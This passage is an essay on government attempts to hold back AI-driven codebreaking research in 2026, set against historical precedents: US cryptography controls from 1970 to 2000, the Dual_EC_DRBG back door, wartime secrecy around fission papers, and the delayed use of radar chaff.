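| Operators of those systems | Equipment that cannot support them goes out of service | By 2030 |
| US Department of War | Every system supports them, then every system uses them | End of 2030, end of 2031 |
| EU member states | High-risk systems, including critical infrastructure, have protection | End of 2030 |
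| British organisations with high-value data | They complete the move | Start of 2031 |
| Cloudflare | It completes its own move | 2027 (previously 2029) |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | They complete their own moves | First half of 2027 (previously several years away) |

Forrester's *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program* gives a later date, 2035, for the full migration of national security systems to post-quantum cryptography. The NCSC's timeline gives large British organisations until the same year to complete their migration.

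Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found, gave themselves about seven months. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that "new information" had led the company to move its date and that it wanted most critical systems finished by the end of March 2027. The governments asked everyone to hurry but did not announce earlier deadlines. Companies that run their own software can move faster than a defence ministry with ships and radios, but 2030 looks late if the people who have seen the evidence want to finish in 2027.

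Commey's formula for a head start gives a rough idea of what the difference means. Suppose the companies take seven months on average to migrate, government agencies take four years, and rivals need a little over a year to repeat the discovery, as in Commey's baseline. Even if nobody publishes the method, the companies have a 64% chance of finishing before a rival repeats the discovery, and the agencies have a 21% chance. These percentages are only illustrative, because the baseline was meant for access to a withheld model, not a mathematical discovery. The agencies would have an even chance only if rivals also needed four years.

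### Unpublished vetting and the rules under discussion

The administration kept quiet about more than the request to pause research. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

A White House official had denied something close to this in July. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the official told CNBC that the government did not approve or reject releases, that cooperation was voluntary, and that companies still decided when and how widely to release a model. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because VandeHei does not name the models, and his "several" may include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government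 recalled openly. Practice may also have changed in the five months between the accounts. A company that withdrew a model after a call from the NSA may also have acted voluntarily in the legal sense, though it would hardly have felt free to refuse.

Defense One (2026) reported in August that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wanted access to all AI models, though his remarks did not show that the voluntary testing scheme was running.

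Press reports also described rules that the NSA was weighing for codebreaking research, including security clearances, limits on commercial users, and a first look at findings. Each would have drawbacks. Clearances could shut out foreign researchers, who make up part of the developers' staff and much of the academic field. Limits on users would stop some attackers but also a bank that wants to test its own encryption, much as filters on commercial models stopped Hugging Face's investigators in July. Anthropic and OpenAI have already moved some way in this direction. They say they are adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

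If the NSA saw AI research on codebreaking before its release, it could warn the people at risk or use any weakness it revealed to read foreign messages, the same choice it already has with software flaws.

### Can a government hold back mathematics?

Officials want time to migrate before the method spreads. According to VandeHei, they also fear that China could steal the developers' work and build on it. A pause leaves less to steal. It should also do the companies little commercial harm, because they don't sell attacks on encryption and a request to both leaves neither behind the other. That may be why this restriction, unlike the June recall, produced no public quarrel.

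The privacy technologist Christopher Soghoian objects that no state can monopolise mathematics. The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wants careful disclosure but argues that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. The joint statement supports them on this point, since two competing companies found weaknesses independently. If both could do it in the same few months, a third team elsewhere probably can too. Chinese developers are only months behind in hacking skill, though nobody has published an equivalent estimate for codebreaking.

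Defenders would not have hurried without a public warning, but the warning also makes the method harder to keep secret. Every foreign codebreaker learned from it that encryption now in use has a weakness, and the joint statement added that the post-quantum standards do not share it, which narrows the search considerably. Rivals would still have to do a good deal of work to find the withheld method, but they now know that the work is likely to succeed.

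A pause could also stop research that defenders need. The world is about to move its secrets to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the best reason to trust them is that capable people and models have tried and failed to break them. Anthropic's lattice papers were a test of this kind. After them, the company was somewhat less confident in the mathematics in the long run, but most experts still advised organisations to carry on with the move, because a much smaller quantum computer would break RSA. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended hybrid schemes, which combine several systems so that an attacker has to break all of them. A hybrid of elliptic curves and ML-KEM would be less reassuring if the elliptic curves are already weak, which makes it more important to keep testing ML-KEM. The NSA's reported proposal for a small team would allow some testing, but not by the outside cryptographers who judged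 the lattice papers within hours of their publication.

Some critics think that the NSA should not be in charge of any of this, because it benefits when other people's encryption is weak. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) reports that Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, thinks AI will inevitably find back doors the agency has hidden in encryption standards, if it has not already. His suspicion has a basis, since in 2014 NIST withdrew Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator promoted by the NSA, after leaked documents pointed to a back door.

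The NSA's advice in December is some evidence against a repeat, because telling the US military and intelligence services to use lattice-based encryption themselves would be reckless if the agency knew of a flaw that China might find. This does not rule out a back door that only the NSA can open. The lattice papers are a better answer to Massie, because outsiders examined those standards with one of the strongest existing models and published their findings.

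Nobody can do the same for the secret findings. Someone who finds a software flaw may normally publish it after about 90 days, but the joint statement gives no date for publishing the methods. Moving to new encryption will take years, so the secrecy could last as long, and meanwhile the NSA could use what it has learned against anyone who has not yet switched.

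## Government control of cryptography, 1970–2000

The NSA's reported request in 2026 for a pause in codebreaking research had precedents. Until the 1970s the agency had few rivals at home, because soldiers and diplomats were almost the only buyers of cryptography. Then banks wanted cryptography to protect their cash machines, and universities began studying it. For the next 25 years the agency tried to slow publication by researchers and sales by companies, and it had much more success with the companies.

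### Two secrets and their rediscovery

Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a secret key over a public channel. Cryptographers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered it first. James Ellis proved in 1970 that it was possible, in 1973 Clifford Cocks devised a version of the algorithm later called RSA, and Malcolm Williamson worked out a key exchange method a few months later. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this work, published the same method from Stanford in 1976, and three MIT researchers announced RSA the next year. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997, according to the NSA profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

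The other secret concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data. DES mixes a message with a secret key in sixteen rounds. One step in each round flips every bit of the message where the key has a 1. If the key is 0110, the message 1010 becomes 1100 and the message 1001 becomes 1111. The two messages differ in their last two bits, and so do the two results, whatever the key is.

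The next step replaces short strings of bits using fixed tables, which produce some differences more often than others. In one DES table, a certain input difference leads to the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs, where an even spread would give 2. An attacker using differential cryptanalysis follows these likely differences through the rounds. When a pair of encrypted messages differs in the predicted way, the attacker can work out parts of the key.

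In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), a member of IBM's design team, revealed that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. The team chose the DES substitution tables so that an attacker using this method would need the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons private because publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers. Critics took the silence as a sign that the tables hid a back door.

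| Method | Insiders had it | Outsiders published it | Head start | Insiders admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | 1997 |
| Key exchange | 1973–74 | 1976 | 2–3 years | 1997 |
| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1988–90 | 14–16 years | 1994 |

Demand probably explains much of the gap. Anyone who thought about how strangers would do business by computer ran into the problem that public-key cryptography solves, and could start work on it without secret knowledge. Differential cryptanalysis is useful only to someone with a cipher to break, and outsiders had few. The main published cipher was DES, which its designers had already protected against the attack, so a researcher who studied it would see little sign that the attack existed.

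That changed when the Japanese company NTT published a weaker cipher, FEAL. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas to attack it in 1988. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that FEAL prompted the first version of their attack. The field was also tiny, with only a few dozen researchers in 1982, who published fewer than 100 papers a year.

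These head starts run only to the first open publication. Soviet cryptographers may have found either method earlier and kept quiet too.

### Attempts to restrain researchers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, warning that publications on cryptography could break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only a home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee concluded he had acted on his own initiative.

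According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), a history in Stanford's magazine, Hellman had tried to avoid a quarrel by asking NSA staff which subjects to leave alone, but they would not tell him. An answer would have shown outsiders which subjects to investigate.

The IEEE went ahead with its symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, not to speak, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. Merkle and Pohlig stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government did not prosecute anyone.

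The Patent Office had more direct powers. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the office ordered Davida to keep the device's principles secret from everyone except federal agents, under penalty of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler received a similar order. The inventors do not seem to have openly defied the orders, but the press reported the protests, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

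Bobby Inman became the NSA's director in the week of Meyer's letter. His staff first drafted a bill that would have let a board keep sensitive work secret for up to five years, with prison for offenders, but it had no chance in Congress. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary system, in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they sent them to journals, and could ignore its advice or appeal to a committee. Hellman voted for the plan. Only Davida voted against it, partly because he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

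Researchers did take part, and by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. Researchers probably complied because the system required little of them, but that also meant it could not hold much back. The agency feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. In effect one already had, because the NSA had reviewed the grant proposal that led to RSA without seeing what might come of it. After *Scientific American* described RSA in 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

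Accounts differ on whether the review ended. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) described it as still in effect and found no lasting harm to research. Inman recalled that people used it for about a decade, until it "fell apart" as cryptography spread. Both could be right if authors stopped sending papers but nobody formally ended the review.

### Export limits and the Clipper chip

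After failing to control cryptography research, the government could still control sales abroad. US law classed encryption as a munition, so an exporter needed a licence naming each customer, and getting one could take weeks or months. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits.

Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain how US export controls also weakened encryption within the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a stronger version for Americans was expensive and made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Most companies therefore sold products with weak encryption, or no encryption, both at home and abroad.

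Each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible keys. The table below applies the search speeds of two machines to four key lengths. One is a 1992 personal computer, which could try every 40-bit key in about a month, and the other is a machine built in 1998 specially to break DES.

| Key length | Where it came up | 1992 computer | 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Quick export approval from 1992 | 1 month | 12 seconds |
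| 48 bits | What the NSA wanted for DES | 21 years | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 5,500 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | What IBM had planned for DES | 1.4 million years | 6.5 years |

The NSA had therefore weakened DES through the length of its key, not its tables. The agency and IBM had compromised on a 56-bit key, although Inman said publicly in 1979 that the charge of tampering was "totally false".

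Large companies obeyed the export rules, but individuals often did not. Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program, PGP, with keys far longer than the rules allowed, and copies spread abroad. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before prosecutors dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily read, and the government did not object.

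In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold part of a key, and police could obtain both parts with a court order. AT&T, which had announced a phone using DES, switched it to Clipper, but almost nobody else cooperated. Landau (2014), in *Under the Radar*, counts 320 public comments on the proposal, nearly all hostile, with objections even from the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

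The government adopted Clipper anyway in February 1994 as a voluntary standard. The FBI bought 9,000 Clipper phones to start the market, and other buyers took fewer than 8,000, most of which went to Venezuela and the Middle East. The chip failed, but officials kept pressing for several years for some form of access to keys.

### Why the limits gave way

Foreign companies could sell strong encryption that American companies could not export. A March 1994 study counted 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries. In 1995 the Commerce Department and the NSA responded with a study that found claims of widespread foreign availability inaccurate. Officials had a stronger argument when they said that few foreigners used strong encryption, because encryption hinders eavesdroppers only when people use it. But American companies were losing the business of foreigners who did want it.

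The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recommended that government policy promote the widespread use of cryptography. This was hard to dismiss as the view of outsiders, because 13 of the 16 panel members had security clearances and many had worked in government. The panel wanted companies to be able to export the Data Encryption Standard (DES) easily.

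In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes. The administration let companies export DES during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to add a way to recover keys, but abandoned that condition before the end of 1998.

Court cases added to the pressure on export controls but did not settle the law. In 1994 officials ruled that a textbook containing encryption programs could leave the country freely, while a disk with the same programs needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish code electronically and won in 1996 and again on appeal in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government issued new export rules before the rehearing and the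 court declared the dispute moot. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the controls violated free speech.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. The group was somewhat lucky to find it after searching only a quarter of the possible keys. Two months later the government eased exports of 56-bit products, which the group had shown a well-funded criminal could break, but by then customers wanted 128 bits.

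The final pressure to relax export controls on encryption came from Congress. In 1999 a bill to free encryption exports passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. The NSA preferred new regulations to a law, because the administration could write the regulations itself. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would relax the controls, and from 14 January 2000 key length hardly affected whether a product could be exported. That July, after the European Union had relaxed its own rules, the United States dropped licence requirements for sales to the EU and several other allies.

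The government gave up the controls that affected shops, banks and home computers, but kept some on sales to other governments and on equipment for protecting large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. Senator Judd Gregg called for new limits on encryption after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but neither the administration nor other members of Congress joined him.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

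Landau writes that the NSA's retreat on export controls gave it a bargaining tool to get more money for breaking into computer networks. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 also describe an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence technical standards.

The standard was Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that computers used to make keys. NIST withdrew it in 2014. The generator uses two fixed public values, and nobody explained where they came from. Anyone who knows the mathematical relationship between them can predict the generator's future output.

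Suppose, using the numbers from the browser and bank example, that the public values are 5 and 10, and only the NSA knows that 10 is the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23. The generator's secret internal number is 7. It divides 5⁷ by 23 and publishes the remainder, 17. It then divides 10⁷ by 23 and keeps the remainder, 14, as its next secret number. An outsider who sees 17 cannot work out 14 without knowing the hidden 3. The NSA divides 17³ by 23, gets the remainder 14, and can predict everything the generator produces from then on. The real method uses points on an elliptic curve, and its published values are slightly shortened, so an attacker also has to try some possibilities for the missing bits.

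The security company RSA made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its widely used toolkit, and NIST approved it in 2006. The method was slower than its rivals, and two Microsoft researchers soon showed publicly that a back door was possible. NIST and RSA kept it until the 2013 Snowden leaks, when both advised against using it. Some products included the weakened method for nearly a decade. NIST had presumably trusted the NSA's expertise, which the law required it to draw on.

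The NSA has never admitted knowing the relationship, so the evidence that it did is circumstantial, though strong. Export limits weakened keys against every attacker, while only someone who held the hidden number could use this back door. The agency also damaged its own defensive work. A 2008 proposal that would have made the back door easier to exploit was written mainly by someone who appears to have worked in the NSA's defensive branch, which had just spent years earning the trust of companies and researchers by supporting strong public standards.

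### Export-grade encryption in 2015

To serve foreign customers under the export limits of the 1990s, programmers gave web software an extra "export-grade" mode that used 512-bit public keys, which are numbers of about 155 digits. Many left this mode in place after the rules changed in 2000, because removing it might have cut off old browsers and keeping it seemed harmless.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack named FREAK. Suppose a customer connects to a bank over a café's wireless network. An attacker on the same network alters the browser's opening message so that it requests an export-grade RSA key, and the bank's server sends one if it still supports that mode. The browser should reject this key because it originally requested a strong one, but many browsers had a flaw that made them accept it. The attacker can then find the prime factors of the key's 512-bit number, which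 by 2015 took only hours on rented computers, and read the traffic.

Logjam, which researchers announced that May, was a similar attack on the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The flaw was in the design of the connection protocol, so even browsers that implemented it correctly were vulnerable. Many servers also used the same public prime number, so an attacker could do most of the computation once for that prime and then break individual connections quickly.

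Browser makers and server operators fixed both flaws, and no large theft is known to have resulted from either attack. But Americans were among those exposed, fifteen years after the end of a policy aimed at foreigners.

### Did the controls buy years of intelligence?

William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told a House committee in 1997 that a bill to relax export controls on encryption would directly threaten national security (*excerpt from William P. Crowell*). His successor, McNamara, still opposed such legislation in *Statement for the Record* (1999), two months before the White House agreed to relax the controls. Diffie and Landau, who criticized the controls, concede that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years.

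They also give a good reason why even weak encryption would have hurt the agency. Interception equipment must select which messages to keep within a fraction of a second. If only a few messages are encrypted, the encryption marks them as interesting. If a few percent of the world's traffic is encrypted, even with 40-bit keys, the agency must store far too much or throw away messages it might want.

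Yet the controls do not explain all of the delay. Inman recalled that strong systems became available and "there was no demand" for them outside governments. Less foreign traffic was encrypted than he had feared. The years after 2000 offer a rough test, because the export barrier was mostly gone. Google did not encrypt Gmail by default until 2010, after intruders had broken into accounts, and Yahoo and Microsoft moved to strengthen their own protection only after the leaks of 2013. Since large American companies waited ten years or more with no legal obstacle, many foreign users would probably have waited in the 1980s even without the controls. The old limits may still have contributed to the later delay, since they had discouraged companies from designing encryption into their products.

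The intelligence gained is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the losses, but the losses were real. In the 1970s Soviet agents listened to the microwave links that carried most American long-distance calls, and their targets included IBM, General Dynamics and Grumman. The NSA warned IBM about the eavesdropping while trying to limit the cryptography companies could use to protect themselves. Inman later cited the theft of F-35 fighter design data as an example of the harm weak security at private companies can do. In 2014 he said that, in hindsight, he would have worried less about protecting the agency's intelligence collection and more about how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to companies as well as the government.

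## Fission papers and radar chaff, 1939–1943

The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers held back very little. Forty years earlier, American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission without any government telling them to, though only after a first attempt had failed. During the same war, British commanders withheld a simple device for blinding radar for fifteen months because they feared Germany would copy it.

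### Szilard's appeal

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits its nucleus. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. In January 1939 nobody had yet shown that it also releases neutrons. If it did, those neutrons could split more atoms and start a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart describes a 1935 letter in which Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. When Szilard heard about fission, he pressed the idea on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi's first response was "Nuts!"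 Fermi then put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% was not a remote possibility if they might die of it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, that physicists might have to stop publishing. He said he would cable if they agreed. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea.

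By mid-March both groups had found the neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued for secrecy. Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers. The Columbia physicists then learned that Joliot's group had already announced the neutrons in *Nature*.

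### One refusal in Paris

Szilard thought secrecy could still work, because nobody had published how many neutrons each fission releases. He expected Joliot to stop publishing too if the Americans did, because otherwise they could read his results while he could not see theirs.

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of Joliot's colleagues, cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would not print them until the danger had passed. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists and a Washington group that had been doing similar work promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that the work could be kept secret but agreed to go along.

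Joliot's group replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had reported the Washington group's work in February. That report concerned neutrons that appear seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this the next day, and Joliot answered that he wanted to publish. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, Smyth blames a letter that had reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Both explanations probably refer to the same work, since the Washington group also published in that journal.

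The French had other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees without official backing. A laboratory that expects its rivals to publish is in the same position as a developer in the two-developer table that expects its rival to sell.

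They were partly wrong to believe that scientists everywhere were working on the question. According to Weart, only Columbia was doing a similar experiment at the time. An agreement between the two laboratories might have kept the number of neutrons secret for a while.

The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April, after George Pegram, the head of the physics department, decided that secrecy was hopeless. By Szilard's account, Pegram relied on a mistake by Rabi, who thought the results had leaked because a physicist he met in Illinois knew them. Szilard said he had told that physicist in confidence.

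A week later the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Columbia's estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5, so the French estimate made it look easier than it was. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research.

### Why the second attempt held

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists continued. By October, almost a hundred articles on fission had appeared worldwide, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. President Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium, but it did nothing about secrecy. At its April 1940 meeting, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

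Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* not to print his own paper on the design of a nuclear reactor. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper too. Turner had predicted that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would turn inside a reactor into a new element that could also undergo fission. That element, plutonium, became the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb.

On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had produced neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons, the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. They had not connected the work with fission, so they had not thought of withholding it. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Leaving the decision to authors works only when they can see how their results could be used.

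Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already setting up a system that relied on journal editors rather than authors. Smyth dates his proposal to a National Research Council meeting in April, while Weart says he wrote to editors around the start of June. Editors sent fission papers to Breit's committee, whose members commented by post. The committee cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Within weeks it controlled everything that American journals printed on fission. The Council formalised the arrangement that June and extended it to other defence research, and within a year 237 journals were cooperating.

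The war explains much of the difference. France was falling as the letters went out, and Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. The war had also stopped publication from the European laboratories that might otherwise have published first, so an American who delayed a paper risked much less.

Breit's plan was also better designed, because it depended on journal editors, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal. Szilard had needed a promise from every laboratory, so one refusal was enough to make his plan fail. Breit was also a member of the National Academy of Sciences writing on behalf of an official committee, whereas Szilard had no job in 1939.

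Both plans were meant to protect scientists' credit for their discoveries, but only Breit's lasted long enough to do so. He promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. This cost the government nothing, unlike the fund Szilard had also proposed to compensate young physicists who gave up publications. Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues (1946) announced the discovery of plutonium in *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, with a note that the journal had received the letter on 28 January 1941 and that publication had waited until the end of the war. Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

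### The graphite measurement

The result that may have mattered most was a measurement of how readily graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs neutrons. Neutrons from fission move too fast to split uranium efficiently, so a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows them without absorbing many. Graphite was the obvious candidate, provided that it absorbed almost none.

Suppose 100 fissions release 250 neutrons. To keep the reaction going, 100 of these must cause new fissions, so 150 can be lost. If 140 escape or are absorbed by the uranium without causing fission, the graphite can absorb no more than 10. A physicist who measures its absorption as 5 will build the reactor, and one who measures it as 20 will look for another material.

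In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side this time and Fermi kept it secret. German physicists made their own measurements later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough.

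Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, because the American value would at least have given the Germans a reason to check their own. But a reactor is only one stage toward a bomb, and Germany might have built a reactor without having time to finish a bomb.

Secrecy also misled allied scientists. French physicists who had escaped to Britain were committed to deuterium as a moderator, and the British followed them in treating carbon as an unlikely choice.

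### What the silence gave away

In July 1940, a few weeks after Breit's committee began work, the *Physical Review* printed a short report by two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, who had found that uranium occasionally splits without being hit by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books notes that the paper directly concerned hundreds of working physicists yet dropped out of public view.

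In 1942, while serving in the air force, Flyorov searched foreign journals for responses to his discovery and found none. He noticed that the leading American physicists had also stopped writing about fission. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. It is hard to say how much difference the letter made, because Soviet spies were also sending reports on British bomb research by then.

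Flyorov hardly needed to deduce the secrecy, since TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced voluntary censorship of scientific publications. It also reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of new material.

The embargo therefore protected particular results, such as the graphite value, and revealed that Americans thought the subject worth hiding. Flyorov still did not know how to build a bomb, but he had learned that capable people thought it might be possible. The NSA's public warning about encryption in December 2026 had a similar side effect.

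### A device anyone could copy

British scientists faced a different problem with radar chaff, because its first use would reveal the whole secret. A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. A strip of metallised paper reflects the pulses most strongly when it is half as long as their wavelength. The German Würzburg radar, which directed guns, searchlights and night fighters, used a wavelength of 53.6 centimetres, so strips of about 27 centimetres would fill its screen with false echoes. The strips, which the British called Window, were cheap and easy to make, and once they had fallen on Germany anybody could pick one up and measure it.

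In April 1942 the British Chiefs of Staff approved the use of chaff strips. An American representative worried that an enemy might use the same trick against the defences of the Panama Canal. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that the strips might also blind the radar in British night fighters, and in early May the commanders put off using them. Cherwell, formerly F. A. Lindemann, was the Oxford physicist to whom Szilard had addressed his plan for secrecy in 1935.

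The secret got out. *Combined Offensive*, part of Britain's official history of the bombing campaign, describes gossip throughout the air force and a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials spread a rumour that the trials had failed. In October 1942 British intelligence judged it "certain" that the Germans understood the principle. Sir Henry Tizard, another senior scientific adviser, thought this settled the matter because there was nothing left to hide. But at a meeting in November, the head of Fighter Command still feared for his night fighters. Sir Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command and had the most to gain, sent a deputy who did not press the point, and the meeting postponed the decision.

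Germany had the same device, which it called Düppel. A wartime German timeline reproduced in *Düppel considerations* shows specialists discussing the threat in January 1942 and officials demanding urgent countermeasures that October. The timeline does not explain why Germany held back its own strips, but the usual explanation is that its commanders also feared the enemy would copy them.

If so, both sides waited for the same reason, but only Germany had a good case for waiting. Chaff helps whichever side sends more bombers, and by 1943 Britain was sending far more. In June the Air Ministry estimated that Germany could sustain only 10 to 15 long-range bombers a night against England.

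### What the delay cost

In March 1943 the Air Staff estimated that chaff would prevent 35% of bomber losses. It attributed 70% of losses to night fighters and thought that half of those fighters depended on radar that chaff could disrupt. The estimate seems to leave out losses to radar-directed guns, which chaff would also have reduced, but the Air Staff also assumed that fighters that lost their radar would shoot down nothing.

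By then fear of imitation was no longer the only obstacle. At a conference on 2 April, officials learned that factories had made too few strips, and in the wrong size. They aimed for 1 May anyway, but the Chiefs of Staff decided to wait until after the invasion of Sicily.

Between 1 April and 14 July the British lost 858 bombers, by one count, and the Germans 27. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, estimated that using chaff in that period would have saved 230 British bombers and their crews, and 16 German ones. The Chiefs of Staff put the British figure at 286, a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength. The estimates differ because Portal used a lower count of 682 losses, and each is about a third of the count it was based on. A heavy bomber carried seven men, so by these estimates between 1,600 and 2,000 of the airmen who were killed or captured might have come home.

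That covers fifteen weeks of a fifteen-month delay. Harris later claimed, in a passage quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, that using the strips in the first months of 1943 would have saved "hundreds of aircraft and thousands of lives". He is not an impartial witness, because his command had stayed silent in November, but the official estimates also suggest that earlier use would have reduced losses.

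On 15 July Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still objected that German bombers might use the strips against British cities. Churchill took personal responsibility for the decision, and Bomber Command got permission to begin on 23 July.

### Hamburg and the German response

On the night of 24 July, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, and each dropped a bundle of strips every minute as it approached and left. Searchlights waved about at random. Twelve aircraft, or 1.5%, failed to return, compared with 6.1% in the previous six heavy raids on the city. At the earlier rate, about 36 more would have been lost. An Air Staff note written two days later claimed that 78 bombers had been saved, but its own percentages do not support that figure.

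The advantage shrank with each raid on the city. The Berlin figures below come from the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, and the rest from *Combined Offensive*.

| Operation in 1943 | Bombers sent | Failed to return |
|---|---|---|
| Ruhr campaign, March to July, before chaff | 18,506 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24 July | 791 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 787 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 777 | 3.5% |
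| Hamburg, 2 August | 740 | 4.0% |
| Berlin, 31 August | 622 | 7.6% |
| Berlin, 3 September | 320 | 6.3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because violent thunderstorms hit the last Hamburg raid, and Berlin was further away and heavily defended. But the Germans were clearly adapting. They realised on 25 July, during a raid on Essen, that the British were using chaff. Two nights later their controllers stopped trying to guide each fighter to a particular bomber and broadcast the course and height of the whole formation instead. By late August, fighter pilots over Berlin were finding bombers by eye in the light of fires and flares, which chaff could not prevent.

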